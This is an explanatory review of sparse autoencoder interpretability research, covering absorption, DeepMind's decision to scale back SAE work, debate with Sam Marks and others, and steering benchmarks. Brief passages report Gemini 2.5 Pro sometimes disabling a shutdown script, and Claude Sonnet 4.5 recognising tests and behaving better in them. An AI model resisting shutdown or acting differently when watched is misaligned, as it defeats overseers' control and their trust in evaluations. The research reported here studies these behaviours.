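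The sparsity penalty directly causes one defect, called absorption. Suppose a model represents "dog" as the sum of a direction for animals and a direction for dogs. An SAE with a latent for each direction must turn on both whenever the text is about a dog, for a penalty of 2λ. It can rebuild the same activation with a single latent that points along the sum, for a penalty of λ. Training therefore favours an "animal" latent that does not turn on for dogs. Someone who uses that latent to find mentions of animals will miss every dog, and won't be able to tell this from the latent's description. The Arabic-script latent that sometimes missed the prefix "al-" may be a real case of absorption.

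Matryoshka SAEs are designed to prevent this. Each small dictionary inside a larger one has to reconstruct the activation on its own, so if it has no latent for dogs, its "animal" latent still has to fire on them. Smith and colleagues found this design encouraging because a modest change to the loss seemed to reduce absorption considerably.

SAEs also miss some concepts. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* noted in December 2025 that larger SAEs find concepts that smaller ones leave in their reconstruction error. That error must therefore include real concepts, not only interference between directions. Nobody can count the missing concepts in a real model, but *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test on synthetic data whose concepts the researchers knew. Three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of those concepts, although they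 explained about 71% of the variance.

Both figures can be true because some concepts account for much more variance than others. If one concept accounts for 70% of the variance and a thousand others share the rest, an SAE that finds only the first will explain 70%. Synthetic data may be harder or easier than real activations, so the recovery rate could be quite different in a language model. The result still supports the team's decision to stop judging SAEs by reconstruction.

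A latent can also have low sensitivity, meaning that it fires on only some of the texts that fit its description. For example, a latent for requests for medical advice might fire on only 30 of every 100 such requests. Its examples would still look convincing, because they include only texts on which it fired. Auto-interpretation could also fail to detect the fault, because the usual test adds random passages on which the latent did not fire, and few random passages contain a request for medical advice. The "living room" latent that did not fire on the French phrase had this kind of fault.

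High-frequency latents have nearly the opposite problem. They fire on a large share of all tokens, sometimes more than a tenth, and often have no recognisable meaning. The L0 penalty does little to prevent them. If pᵢ is the share of tokens on which latent i fires, the average penalty is:

λ(p₁ + p₂ + … + p_M)

Ten latents that each fire on 5% of tokens add up to 0.5. One latent that fires on 41% and nine that fire on 1% also add up to 0.5, so training has no reason to prefer the first set. Smith and colleagues added a term that grows with the square of the frequency. In simplified notation, with ν as the frequency at which the new term equals the old one:

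λ Σᵢ (pᵢ + pᵢ²/ν)

With ν = 0.1, the penalty is 0.75λ for the first set and 2.19λ for the second. The team trained SAEs with 131,000 latents in this way on data from the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The new penalty removed most of the high-frequency latents and made reconstruction only slightly worse. Interpretability scores tended to rise when the team weighted them by how often each latent fired.

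The team was still unsure whether this was an improvement. It had not tested the new SAEs on steering or probing. Training might have split each troublesome latent into several rarer ones that made no more sense, and some of the lost latents might have represented something real that nobody could interpret. When a commenter on the post raised similar doubts, a team member agreed that this was plausible and said they would probably have checked further if they had been continuing SAE work.

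### How much several failures can show

Smith and colleagues said they found it "unexpectedly hard" to decide what any one result should change. A success might come from a cherry-picked case, and a failure might come from a task poorly suited to SAEs. Even several successes might not justify the cost of training and research. They did not consider any single negative result strong evidence, and were more worried by the shortage of positive ones.

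The team had five negative results, counting its own experiment. Suppose a broadly useful method would win half of all fair comparisons and a niche method one in ten. Five losses in a row would then be about 19 times as likely for the niche method (0.9⁵/0.5⁵). These win rates are invented, but the conclusion does not depend much on their exact values.

The ratio depends much more on whether the five results are independent, and they are not. Three compare SAE probes with linear probes, three come from papers that members of the DeepMind team co-wrote, and most of the experiments used Google's Gemma models and SAEs. If the five results provide only as much evidence as two independent ones, the ratio falls to about 3. That is still evidence against SAEs being broadly useful, but a reader who began with high hopes for them could reasonably remain somewhat hopeful.

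The calculation also doesn't measure discovery. A method that was excellent at finding unexpected concepts but poor at everything else would still have lost all five comparisons. Nanda wrote that finding "unknown unknowns" remained promising, and that the team had tested the other hopes for sparse autoencoders.

The team chose harmful requests as its test because it expected SAEs to have an advantage there, so their loss is stronger evidence against them than a loss on a random task would be. But afterwards Smith and colleagues were less confident that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data, which raises doubt about whether the test was the right one. They also found it extremely hard to tell which defects were fundamental and which were fixable, so they could not predict how good future SAEs would be.

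The team needed less evidence to scale back its own work than it would have needed to make a general claim about SAEs. It only had to believe that its researchers could achieve more elsewhere, and a run of disappointing results is a sensible reason to believe that. Its opinion about the whole field, which it offered as speculation, is harder to support because it depends on how many people were working on SAEs and what else they might have done.

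### Model diffing and simpler methods

In the announcement, the team named three areas it wanted to explore. One was model diffing, which compares two versions of a model, usually before and after fine-tuning, to find out what the training changed. The other two were models that researchers train to deceive, and "thinking" models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer.

The team kept using SAE-like methods in this work. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, June 2025) describes first results from sparse dictionaries, the family of methods that includes SAEs. One such method, the crosscoder, learns a common set of latents for the base model and the fine-tuned model, with a direction for each latent in each model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper, identifies two problems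 with this method. Because of them, a latent with no direction in the base model may not represent a concept that fine-tuning introduced.

Other projects did not use latents. In one, the team supervised Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin as they compared a reasoning model with its base model. They measured how much the two models' predictions differed at each token of text that the reasoning model had written. Few of the differences were large, and many of the large ones came at the start of sentences in which the model reconsiders a step, such as those that begin with "Wait". After "Wait", the base model could continue the text fairly well.

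This suggested that the base model could already backtrack but could not reliably identify when it should. Venhoff and Arcuschin tested the idea by generating text with the base model and using the reasoning model to determine when to backtrack. At those points, they applied a steering vector to make the base model backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

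In another study, the team asked why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted being shut down. The model was warned that the computer would shut down before it finished a list of maths problems, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The researchers began by reading its chain of thought, which suggested that the model was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied. They did not need SAEs or any other method of examining the model's internals.

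### What the team thought of its SAE work by December 2025

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published on 1 December 2025, turned these habits into a general policy. The team had given up the aim of reverse-engineering nearly all of a model. Instead, it would choose a goal that matters for the safety of advanced AI and find a "proxy task" on current models that measures progress towards it. It would start with the simplest methods and develop new ones only after prompting, probing, steering and reading the chain of thought had failed.

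SAEs were one of the main examples of what had gone wrong in earlier work. Google DeepMind wrote that its team had spent much of 2024 on them and had made "significant tactical errors". The team had wanted to know whether SAEs could provide an interpretable representation of any activation, but felt it had learned little about this in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*. It had found designs with lower reconstruction error, but nobody knew how low the error had to be or what a given improvement would make possible. The team had learned far more from experiments on tasks such as probing and unlearning.

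The team gave the same explanation for the decision as in March. It had not found SAEs useful enough to justify the amount of work going into them, though it did not think them useless. It considered them a powerful tool for discovery, and cited the auditing game, in which researchers uncovered a model's hidden goal. For researchers who already know what they want to study, it recommended building a dataset for that purpose. It also acknowledged a counterexample to its view of probes. Nguyen and colleagues had found SAEs better for classifiers that detect personal information, although the SAE did worse on English-only data.

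The DeepMind team drew a further lesson from work at Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 0% for misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, because it had become better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. The vector that worked best came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not improve on it. DeepMind's researchers wrote that in 2024 they would certainly have predicted that SAEs would make this kind of steering easier.

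Another possible explanation for the rise to 8% is that the vector contained something related to misalignment and so caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. The DeepMind team mentioned this possibility but did not think it had happened. It matters more for interpreting the test than for the comparison with SAEs.

### Gemma Scope 2 and the probes in Gemini

Less than three weeks later, the same team released a much larger set of SAEs. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) covers every size of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It includes SAEs and transcoders for every layer of both the pretrained and chat versions of each model. The team trained over a trillion parameters in total and stored about 110 petabytes of data.

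The team denied that releasing Gemma Scope 2 was a reversal. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, dated 22 December 2025, repeats that fundamental research on tools like SAEs remained a lower priority, and offers the release as a service to other researchers. The design draws on what the team had learned by March. A frequency penalty prevents high-frequency latents, a Matryoshka loss is meant to reduce absorption, and every SAE for a pretrained model has a version fine-tuned for the chat model. The announcement recommends that most people looking for latents linked to a behaviour use SAEs with 262,000 latents and an L0 of 30 to 60. It reports no comparison with linear probes or prompting, so it does not show whether the new training would have changed the results of early 2025.

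In a companion piece to the December policy, Google DeepMind listed SAEs among the methods for generating hypotheses about a model's behaviour. For monitoring, it preferred probes. A probe reuses activations that the model computes anyway, so running one on every conversation takes very little extra compute. The team proposed probes as the first layer of a monitoring system, followed by more resource-intensive checks on whatever they flag. In a job advertisement, Google DeepMind said that successful applicants would try simple techniques like probing before fancy ones like SAEs, and would move to a different problem if their methods did not beat a baseline such as changing the system prompt. They would also help build probes that detect people using a deployed system for cyberattacks.

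Probing had been the baseline in March 2025, and by January 2026 such probes were in use in production versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues thank Gemini Introspection, a Google group they had collaborated with, for adding them.

The team's position on SAEs seems not to have changed in 2026. In the middle of the year, Google DeepMind still described SAEs on its Gemma Scope web page as "microscopes" for finding the source of problems inside a model, and said that Matryoshka training had fixed flaws in the earlier set. The page presented SAEs as tools for other people's research and did not announce a return to fundamental work on them.

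## Replies to the decision: what a loss to a linear probe shows

People who replied to the DeepMind team argued mainly about whether losing to a linear probe is evidence against SAEs or against the choice of task. Hardly anyone disputed the team's numbers. Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher who had used SAEs to correct a biased classifier, gave the most detailed reply.

### Would a perfect SAE have passed?

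Neel Nanda had written that the team's work tested two of the original hopes for SAEs, crisp latents and a complete decomposition. Marks disagreed. He thought that even if an SAE split the activations perfectly and completely into concepts people understand, sparse probes on its latents might still generalise no better than dense ones.

Suppose most of the harmless prompts in a training set are questions and none of the harmful ones are. A perfect SAE has a clean latent for danger and an equally clean one for question marks. If the danger latent sorts 95% of the training prompts correctly and the question-mark latent sorts 97%, a probe limited to one latent will use the question-mark latent. It will then misclassify harmful questions, even though nothing is wrong with the SAE.

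Marks thought the team had really tested the claim that classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. He thought this might have been true, found the arguments for it somewhat weak, and was grateful to the team for checking. But he argued that if the claim is false, it is false for every method of finding concepts, so the result is evidence about the limits of interpretability more than about SAEs. He also saw no strong reason to have expected interpretability to help with this task, and was disappointed by the applications researchers had been choosing.

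Nanda replied that if the case for SAEs is that they are useful, they should be useful for tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. He counted the large gap against SAEs, whether it arose because harmful intent isn't a real concept in the model or because the SAEs were bad. He agreed that the field could choose its tasks much better and asked for suggestions.

Marks's objection is a good one for the sparse probes, but it doesn't cover the team's other measurement, which used dense probes trained on SAE reconstructions. With a perfect SAE, the reconstruction x̂ would equal the activation x, so a dense probe would do equally well trained on either. Smith and colleagues found that the probe trained on x̂ did clearly worse on unfamiliar data. This comparison doesn't assume that sparse classifiers generalise better. It is direct evidence that these SAEs did not decompose the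 activations completely, though it doesn't show how crisp the individual latents were.

Marks agreed that poor reconstruction and unclear latents should lower people's opinion of SAEs in particular, if they had not expected such defects. But he argued that when SAEs lose to a method that involves no interpretability, people should almost always conclude that interpretability as a whole is less needed than they thought. He counted linear probes as such a method when researchers use them only as classifiers and never examine the direction the probes have learned.

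He treated the discovery of faults in datasets differently. Kantamneni and colleagues found such faults with a linear probe by examining what it had learned, which is arguably interpretability too. Some of the credit therefore moved from SAEs to another interpretability method.

If Marks is right about this, the DeepMind team should have become less optimistic about more than SAEs. Arthur Conmy said he had. Another member of the team largely agreed with Marks but still thought interpretability was worth working on, because methods that ignore a model's internals might stop being good enough as models change.

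Marks also described a version of the experiment that he would consider fair, in which a person reads what the latents respond to and decides which ones the probe may use or must ignore. Fomin later found that removing suspicious latents barely changed the classifier, which is discouraging. But Fomin picked those latents by their weights, and a person judging their meaning might have chosen others.

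### Can an SAE probe do anything a linear probe can't?

A commenter on DeepMind's post thought the comparison between SAE probes and linear probes was unfair. An SAE reconstructs activations imperfectly, so its latents contain less information than the activations do. The latents are also "basically linear". The commenter concluded that an SAE probe, especially a sparse one, can learn only a subset of the functions that a linear probe can, and so starts with a big disadvantage.

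For a single latent this is nearly correct. The latent's value is w·x + b when it fires and zero otherwise. A linear probe with weights w would therefore rank inputs in the same order, except among those where the latent is zero, which the latent leaves tied. With its cut-off at the latent's threshold, the probe would give the same yes-or-no answers as checking whether the latent fires.

The claim is false with several latents, because a sum of thresholded latents is not a linear function of the activation. The three colours in the plane, with the latents' threshold again at 0.6, are a small example. The task is to tell whether any colour is present, given that at most one is.

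| Activation | Linear probe with w = −d₃ | Sum of the three latents | Is a colour present? |
|---|---|---|---|
| d₁ | 0.5 | 1 | yes |
| d₂ | 0.5 | 1 | yes |
| d₃ | −1 | 1 | yes |
| none | 0 | 0 | no |

The SAE probe is always right. No linear probe can be, whatever its weights, because the three directions add up to zero:

w·d₁ + w·d₂ + w·d₃ = w·(d₁ + d₂ + d₃) = 0

The three scores can't all be positive, so at least one colour scores no higher than the empty activation. The best possible AUROC for a linear probe here is two-thirds.

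Harmful intent could be a category of this kind, since violence, fraud, or poison can each make a request harmful. But an activation in a real model has thousands of entries, so the directions for a few kinds of harm are unlikely to cancel out. A linear probe can usually add those directions together and score every kind highly. The extra power of an SAE probe may therefore help little in practice.

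The commenter is right that latents can't contain information that the activation lacks, so no classifier on the latents can beat the best possible classifier on the activation. But a linear probe is a very simple classifier, and a transformation can lose some information and still make the rest easier for a simple classifier to use.

DeepMind's probe on reconstructions shows what happened in one real case. Since x̂ = Df + c, the probe's score, leaving out its own constant, is:

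w·x̂ = Σᵢ (w·dᵢ)fᵢ + w·c

The output of a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction is a weighted sum of the latents plus a constant, with w·dᵢ as the weight on latent i. The probe is therefore an SAE probe that can use every latent. It could mathematically have beaten the probe on the original activations, so only an experiment could show whether the SAE put it at a disadvantage. It did worse, which shows that the SAE did.

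A smaller set of functions can even help on unfamiliar data if it excludes the misleading ones. The commenter understood that the team had hoped for this, but thought it would work only if the model's concepts were similar to those of the people who had labelled the data.

To explain the difficulty, the commenter invented the word "schmarmful" for a concept in the model that has a 0.98 correlation with the benchmarks' definition of harmful intent. A sparse probe would use the latent for "schmarmful" and a few others that happen to correct its mistakes on the training data, but there is no particular reason for those corrections to work on other data. A dense probe can learn the benchmarks' definition more directly from the labels. The commenter thought interpretability researchers should still want to find the model's concept. Similarly, a general whose foreign soldiers have a slightly different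 idea of honour can predict their behaviour better by learning their idea than by insisting on his own.

This could explain how an SAE might describe a model faithfully and still lose to a linear probe. It does not help a developer who wants to block harmful requests, because the developer's definition of harm is what matters. Another difficulty is that the dense probe transferred almost perfectly between datasets from different sources, so their definitions of harm can't have been very different.

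The commenter suggested testing whether SAEs can predict the model's future behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse a prompt it has only partly read. Smith and colleagues had deliberately ignored whether the model complied. In a test on refusals, the model's behaviour would supply the correct answers, so a mismatch between the model's concept and the labeller's could no longer explain a loss. SAEs might well lose this test too, because researchers can train a dense probe on refusals as easily as on anything else they can label.

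### SHIFT and the deleted words

For some problems, there is no data to train a dense probe on. Marks thought only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability came from discovering problems nobody had anticipated, and most of it came from overseeing a model's reasoning when no data isolate the part people want to detect or remove.

As an example, he compared a model that tells people what they already believe is correct with one that tells them what it has worked out to be correct. Both models give the same answers when the people are right. When the people are wrong, they can't label the examples correctly, so it may be hard to collect data that separate the two kinds of reasoning.

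Marks and colleagues had tried out a method for such cases in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). They called it SHIFT, for Spurious Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming, and tested it on a collection of professional biographies called Bias in Bios. The task is to tell nurses from professors. In the training data all the professors are men and all the nurses are women, while in the test data gender and profession are unrelated. A classifier trained in the ordinary way partly learns to detect gender. SHIFT removes this bias in four steps:

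1. Train a linear probe on the biased biographies. Marks and colleagues used layer 4 of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and averaged the activations over all the tokens in a biography.
2. Find the SAE latents that influence the probe's answers.
3. Have a person inspect these latents and pick out the ones that are irrelevant to the task, which here means those related to gender.
4. Set those latents to zero. If desired, train the probe further on the same biased data.

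The person has to recognise a latent for gender but does not need biographies of male nurses or female professors. The only other technique Marks knew of for these conditions was the concept bottleneck network, which bases its decisions on concepts that people have named.

Deleting words worked about as well. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* describes an experiment that removed gender-related tokens from the biased biographies and trained a probe on the remaining text. That probe reached 92.7% accuracy on the unbiased test data, compared with 89% for a probe trained on unbiased biographies, which should have been close to the best possible. The difference is probably partly due to chance, since it came from a single random seed.

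The word-deletion probe used the output of another model's embedding layer, which represents each token independently of the others. The classifier could therefore identify the professions from individual words, without a more abstract representation of what a nurse does. An SAE whose latents responded only to particular words could have passed this test. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* concludes that the task is too simple to validate SHIFT.

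Marks agreed that word deletion matches SHIFT on this task. In his reply he distinguished between showing that a method works as intended and showing that it beats the alternatives. SHIFT had passed the first test, which it could have failed if zeroing the gender latents had left enough information about gender for the classifier to keep using. But it had not beaten the alternatives, and Marks thought that people often underrate the importance of doing so.

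Marks also warned against assuming that SHIFT would succeed on harder tasks where word deletion would obviously fail. SHIFT might have worked only because removing its gender latents was equivalent to deleting gendered words, in which case it would fail on those tasks too. He saw "very weak evidence" that SHIFT works more generally, some of it from runs that left out the latents at the embedding layer. He proposed comparing SHIFT with word deletion on other tasks and suggested one that used Amazon reviews.

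Marks did mention that SHIFT can reveal a correlation nobody has noticed, whereas word deletion requires knowing which words to delete. In his later reply to the DeepMind team, he put little weight on this advantage and wasn't sure interpretability was useful for discovering such correlations. He was more impressed that SHIFT could remove a known correlation without separate data. The word-deletion result had made him less confident that this would work on a harder task, but he still thought interpretability could solve problems of this kind and almost nothing else had a chance.

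One could also object that SHIFT used separate data indirectly, because people interpret latents by looking at what activates them in ordinary text, which includes male nurses and female professors. Marks replied that people could probably have interpreted the latents about as well from the biased biographies alone. Without an experiment to test this, nobody knows how much the ordinary text contributed.

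A commenter asked Marks whether the problem would arise in practice. Interpretability takes a lot of work, and the same work might produce the missing data. For nurses and professors it certainly would, because anyone can find or write a biography of a female professor. The demonstration therefore isn't a case where the missing data is hard to get, which is what is supposed to make SHIFT necessary. A model that repeats people's mistaken beliefs is a more convincing example, but no one had tried SHIFT on anything like it.

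Even the DeepMind team's main example of an SAE success with a clear baseline lacked a relevant comparison. The company Benchify wanted a language model to write software tests without regular expressions. Its prompt worked for its other requirements, but when Benchify changed the prompt to rule out regular expressions, the model began to ignore some of the other requirements. Adam Karvonen and colleagues solved the problem with an SAE. An alternative was rejection sampling, which here means having the model write several versions and discarding any that contain a regular expression. In a discussion on *All of Sam Marks's Comments + Replies*, Karvonen called it "a strong baseline that we hadn't considered" and suspected that it would do well.

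That works because a simple program can find regular expressions in code. Karvonen wrote that his group was looking for tasks where success can't be checked by matching text, since steering was most likely to be practical there. Like Marks, he expected SAEs to help most where it is hard to check the output or collect labels. By spring 2025, neither had a demonstration in which simpler methods clearly failed.

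### SAEs as one method among others

Tom McGrath, a co-founder of the interpretability company Goodfire, began the exchange that Marks copied to LessWrong. The phrase "fundamental SAE research" confused him. He preferred to talk about "interpreter models", because he cared about interpreting models and was not attached to any one method. He was excited about unsupervised learning, which needs no labels and which he called "the only way to actually learn something new".

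If that is the goal, the failure of one kind of SAE is weak evidence about whether a later interpreter model will succeed. Nanda replied that people had first claimed more for SAEs than discovery alone. McGrath's position is also difficult to test, because a comparison can count against a particular SAE but not against a goal. Someone who takes this view therefore needs to say what a good interpreter model should be able to do and by when. The DeepMind team had already extended its doubts to transcoders and crosscoders, and would presumably need more than another change of design to be persuaded.

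Another member of the DeepMind team, replying to Marks on LessWrong, compared SAEs to clustering algorithms, which sort data into groups without labels. Clustering can give a quick first impression of a dataset, but it often leaves things out or draws boundaries in odd places, so people have to correct the results by hand. Once they have a hypothesis, a method trained on labels will probably work better. The team member no longer expected SAEs to find the "true representational directions" of a language model.

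On this view, the SAEs' loss to a linear probe is unsurprising, because the team already knew which concept it wanted to find. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues also distinguish acting on known concepts from discovering unknown ones. The team member doubted that SAEs were clearly better even for discovery, since other methods might suggest hypotheses equally well without access to the model's internals or the large initial cost of training an SAE.

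Marks agreed with most of this and said he had been treating SAEs as a fancy kind of clustering all along. He had not fully realised how many people valued them as a step towards "enumerative safety", a plan that depends on an exhaustive and highly accurate account of what goes on inside a model. He thought those people had good reason to be disappointed. But he doubted that such an account would be much more useful than a vague and approximate one, and thought that if interpretability was ever going to be useful, vague interpretability should be useful already.

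Marks and the DeepMind team disagreed less than the first exchange suggested. Neither expected SAEs to list a model's true concepts, and both wanted to judge SAEs by what they could do. They still disagreed about whether problems like the one SHIFT addresses are common enough to matter.

### Anthropic, Amodei and the critics

In the same week as DeepMind's post, Anthropic published *Circuit Tracing* (2025), which introduced the cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each CLT latent reads from the residual stream at one layer and helps reproduce the model's computation at that layer and later ones. This lets researchers trace how some latents activate others as the model answers a particular prompt. For example, when Anthropic's model completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the path to "Austin" went through latents for Texas.

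The paper tackles a different problem and was not a response to DeepMind's result. A linear probe can show that information about Texas is present at some layer, but not how the model used that information to answer "Austin". CLTs could therefore be valuable even if their latents made poor classifiers. But they also have a sparsity penalty, so they may miss or distort concepts for some of the same reasons as SAEs.

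Conmy called the work exciting, but saw "a lot of ifs" before SAEs would contribute much to safety. The team member who had compared SAEs to clustering liked the work's tools for cutting the enormous graphs down to a readable size. They also liked that the work allowed some manual correction of the results, and took this to mean that researchers were giving up on finding a "true basis".

In April 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a much broader case for interpretability in his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He described SAEs as an important advance and hoped that interpretability could reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. He also urged other companies, including Google DeepMind, to put more resources into the field. He does not discuss DeepMind's negative results, but they are relevant to his goal because detecting problems is partly classification,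 and a linear probe had just outperformed SAEs at classifying a known problem. The result is only weak evidence about how the methods compare on problems that nobody has named or can label.

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (May 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott took the opposite side, arguing that large neural networks are too complex to reduce to mechanisms a person can understand. They compared the problem to weather, which nobody predicts by following individual molecules. They cited DeepMind's decision to scale back its SAE work as one of several disappointments in the field. They recommended representation engineering instead, which studies how a whole network represents a concept.

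DeepMind's experiment supports advocates of representation engineering in one respect. Representation engineering often learns a direction from labelled examples, as difference in means does, and such methods had beaten SAEs. But the experiment does not show that mechanisms are impossible to find, because a badly trained SAE could lose to a probe even if the network had a simple structure.

The argument from complexity is strongest against enumerative safety. Marks had never relied on a complete account of a model, so he cared more about whether an incomplete one could do something that labelled data could not. Representation engineering doesn't remove the need for labelled data when it requires examples that separate the concept from everything else.

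## Steering and detection tested again, mid-2025 to late 2026

From May 2025 onwards, researchers repeated the steering and detection tests with other latents, SAE designs and language models. Steering looked easier to improve than detection. The SAE's low steering score on AxBench could have come from poor latents or from a poor choice among good ones, and the second problem is easy to correct.

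### Choosing latents by their effect on the output

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, attributed the weak steering results for SAEs in AxBench to the choice of latents. They distinguish latents that respond to a pattern in the text the model reads from latents that make the model more likely to write certain words. The labels in AxBench were based only on the text that activates each latent.

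To find latents that affect the output, Arad and colleagues compute an output score in three steps:

1. Multiply the latent's decoder direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activation into a score for every token. The 20 tokens with the highest scores are the ones the latent should promote.
2. Give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and turn the latent up by ten times the value of the most active latent.
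3. Among the 20 tokens, take the one that the model now ranks highest as its next word.

If that token has rank r in a vocabulary of V tokens, and probability p, then:

output score = (1 − r/V) · p

The full definition subtracts the same quantity for the unsteered model, but this subtraction matters little when the prompt is neutral. The calculation takes one run of the model per latent and needs no labelled examples.

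A latent in layer 8 that fires on the word "primary" has a low output score of 0.000005. At high strength, it made the model repeat "school" over and over, as if continuing from "primary". A latent in layer 22 that promotes the word "hair" has an output score of 0.81. At a suitable strength, it made the model continue "She saw" with a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess.

Arad and colleagues scored 100 random latents from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of the layers, latents tended to fire on the same words that they promote, but their output scores were near zero. High output scores appeared mostly in the last third. Few latents scored high on both measures, and those that did often made the model write neighbouring words, such as "lenses" for a latent whose top token is "contact".

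The team first tested dropping all latents with an output score below 0.9. The average number of promoted tokens in a short steered text rose from about 0.5 to between 1.1 and 1.4, while dropping the same number of latents at random made no difference. The test counts the same 20 tokens that define the output score, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. AxBench is a better check because a separate model judges the answers. The table shows the AxBench results for Gemma-2-9B, using the scores Wu and colleagues published for the other methods.

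| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, published AxBench score | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, new run without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, only latents with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The filtered SAE scored about three times as high as the published one. The filter accounts for most of the gain at layer 20, but at layer 31, three-quarters of the gain appeared in the new run before any filtering. Arad and colleagues suggest that they may have drawn different instructions from those in AxBench, or that the judge's ratings are unstable. They did not rerun the other methods, whose scores might have risen for the same reason.

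The filtered scores also seem to average only the concepts whose latents passed, whereas the other methods were scored on all the concepts. In the team's sample from all layers, even a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of the latents. The remaining concepts are presumably closely tied to a few words, like hair, and ReFT-r1 and LoRA might also do better on those. The filter doesn't help a user who wants one of the rejected concepts.

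The result is still good evidence that many of the latents in AxBench had little effect on the output, and that this partly explains why SAE steering failed so often. Prompting remained about twice as good as the filtered SAE at both layers, even though the comparison favoured the SAE.

### Do more interpretable SAEs steer better?

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked whether a high interpretability score predicts good steering. They trained 90 SAEs with about 16,000 latents each, across three language models, five SAE designs and six L0 levels from about 50 to 820. They measured interpretability by auto-interpretation and steering by the AxBench score, averaged over 100 of each SAE's latents.

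The researchers used Kendall's τ to compare the SAEs' rankings by interpretability and by steering performance. τ is the number of pairs in which the more interpretable SAE also steers better, minus the number in which it steers worse, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 if the rankings agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated. Over all 90 SAEs, τ was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE steered better in about 65% of the pairs.

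The association was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54 for an L0 of about 50. At the two highest levels of L0, it was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Each level had only 15 SAEs, so these figures are rough. The DeepMind team had similarly found that auto-interpretation scores poorly predicted which SAE would best detect harmful requests.

Wang and colleagues then proposed choosing latents by turning each one up and measuring how much this changes the model's confidence in its few most likely next tokens. They prefer latents that cause a large change in either direction, whichever tokens are involved. On Gemma-2-2B, the average steering score was 0.133 without selection, 0.233 with the output score from Arad and colleagues, and 0.328 with the new measure. On Gemma-2-9B, the corresponding scores were 0.142, 0.255 and 0.289.

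The paper reports an average improvement of 52.52% over the output score. The average scores for the three models imply smaller gains of 41%, 37% and 13%, so the 52.52% may be an average over individual SAEs. The team also tested several subsets of latents for each SAE and kept the best one, so some of the improvement may be due to chance.

After selection, the correlation between an SAE's interpretability and its gain in steering score was −0.07, close to zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the latents that steer best. That conclusion goes further than their measurement supports, because they define the gain as a percentage of the starting score. An SAE that rises from 0.10 to 0.30 gains 200%, while one that rises from 0.20 to 0.40 gains 100%. If the more interpretable SAEs started with higher scores, they could still have steered better after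 selection without showing a larger percentage gain.

Ranking single latents may also miss good combinations. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that adding more top-ranked latents eventually stops improving steering and can make it worse. In one test, the researchers kept the top half of a set of latents and replaced the other half with random picks from nearby ranks. Some of the mixed sets steered better than the original. If the researchers drew many such sets, a few would do better by chance, but the ranking evidently did not find the best set.

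### Labels from tagged forum posts

Jørgensen and Hansen replaced both the labels and the method of choosing latents. They took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, including cooking, law and sports, where users tag each post with its topics. For each latent, they computed the share of a post's tokens on which it fires. They treated a share above a threshold as a prediction that the post has a given tag, then looked for the tag that each latent predicted best.

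They measure the match with a variant of F1:

calibrated F1 = 2TP / (2TP + c·FP + FN)

c = π(1 − π₀) / (π₀(1 − π))

TP is the number of tagged posts that the latent finds, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses. π is the share of posts that have the tag, and π₀ is a fixed reference share, set to 0.001. Ordinary F1 has c = 1, so an equally good latent scores higher on a common tag than on a rare one. The weight c corrects for this by scoring every tag as if one post in a thousand had it.

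Suppose 100 of 1,000 posts have the tag "baseball", and a latent finds 60 of them with two false alarms. Its ordinary F1 is 120/(120 + 2 + 40) = 0.74. The calibrated score multiplies the false alarms by the weight c, which is 111 here, so it falls to 120/(120 + 222 + 40) = 0.31. To score well, a latent must fire almost only on its topic.

Jørgensen and Hansen dropped tags with too few posts and latents with a very low output score, then kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag. They clamped each latent at values from 100 to 575 while Gemma-2-9B answered 20 everyday instructions, and chose the best value for each pair by cross-validation. They had tuned the procedure on layer 32 with seven of the forums, and held out layer 17 and the other four forums as a check.

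On several forums, the SAE scored about as high as LoRA had in AxBench, far above the original SAE result. It still did worse than prompting. Prompting also improved with the new labels, probably because the tags are simpler than Neuronpedia's descriptions. When the researchers looked only at whether the concept was present, most of the gap between the SAE and prompting disappeared, so the gap in overall scores must come largely from answers that ignore the instruction or read badly. Jørgensen and Hansen call this kind of steering "controlled damage" and do not recommend it for products.

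The procedure also picked more effective latents, so better labels explain only part of the improvement. The selected latents steered better than random ones when both kept their original Neuronpedia labels. This was true even without the output score, which made only a modest difference. The SAEs with a high L0 steered about as well as the sparsest ones.

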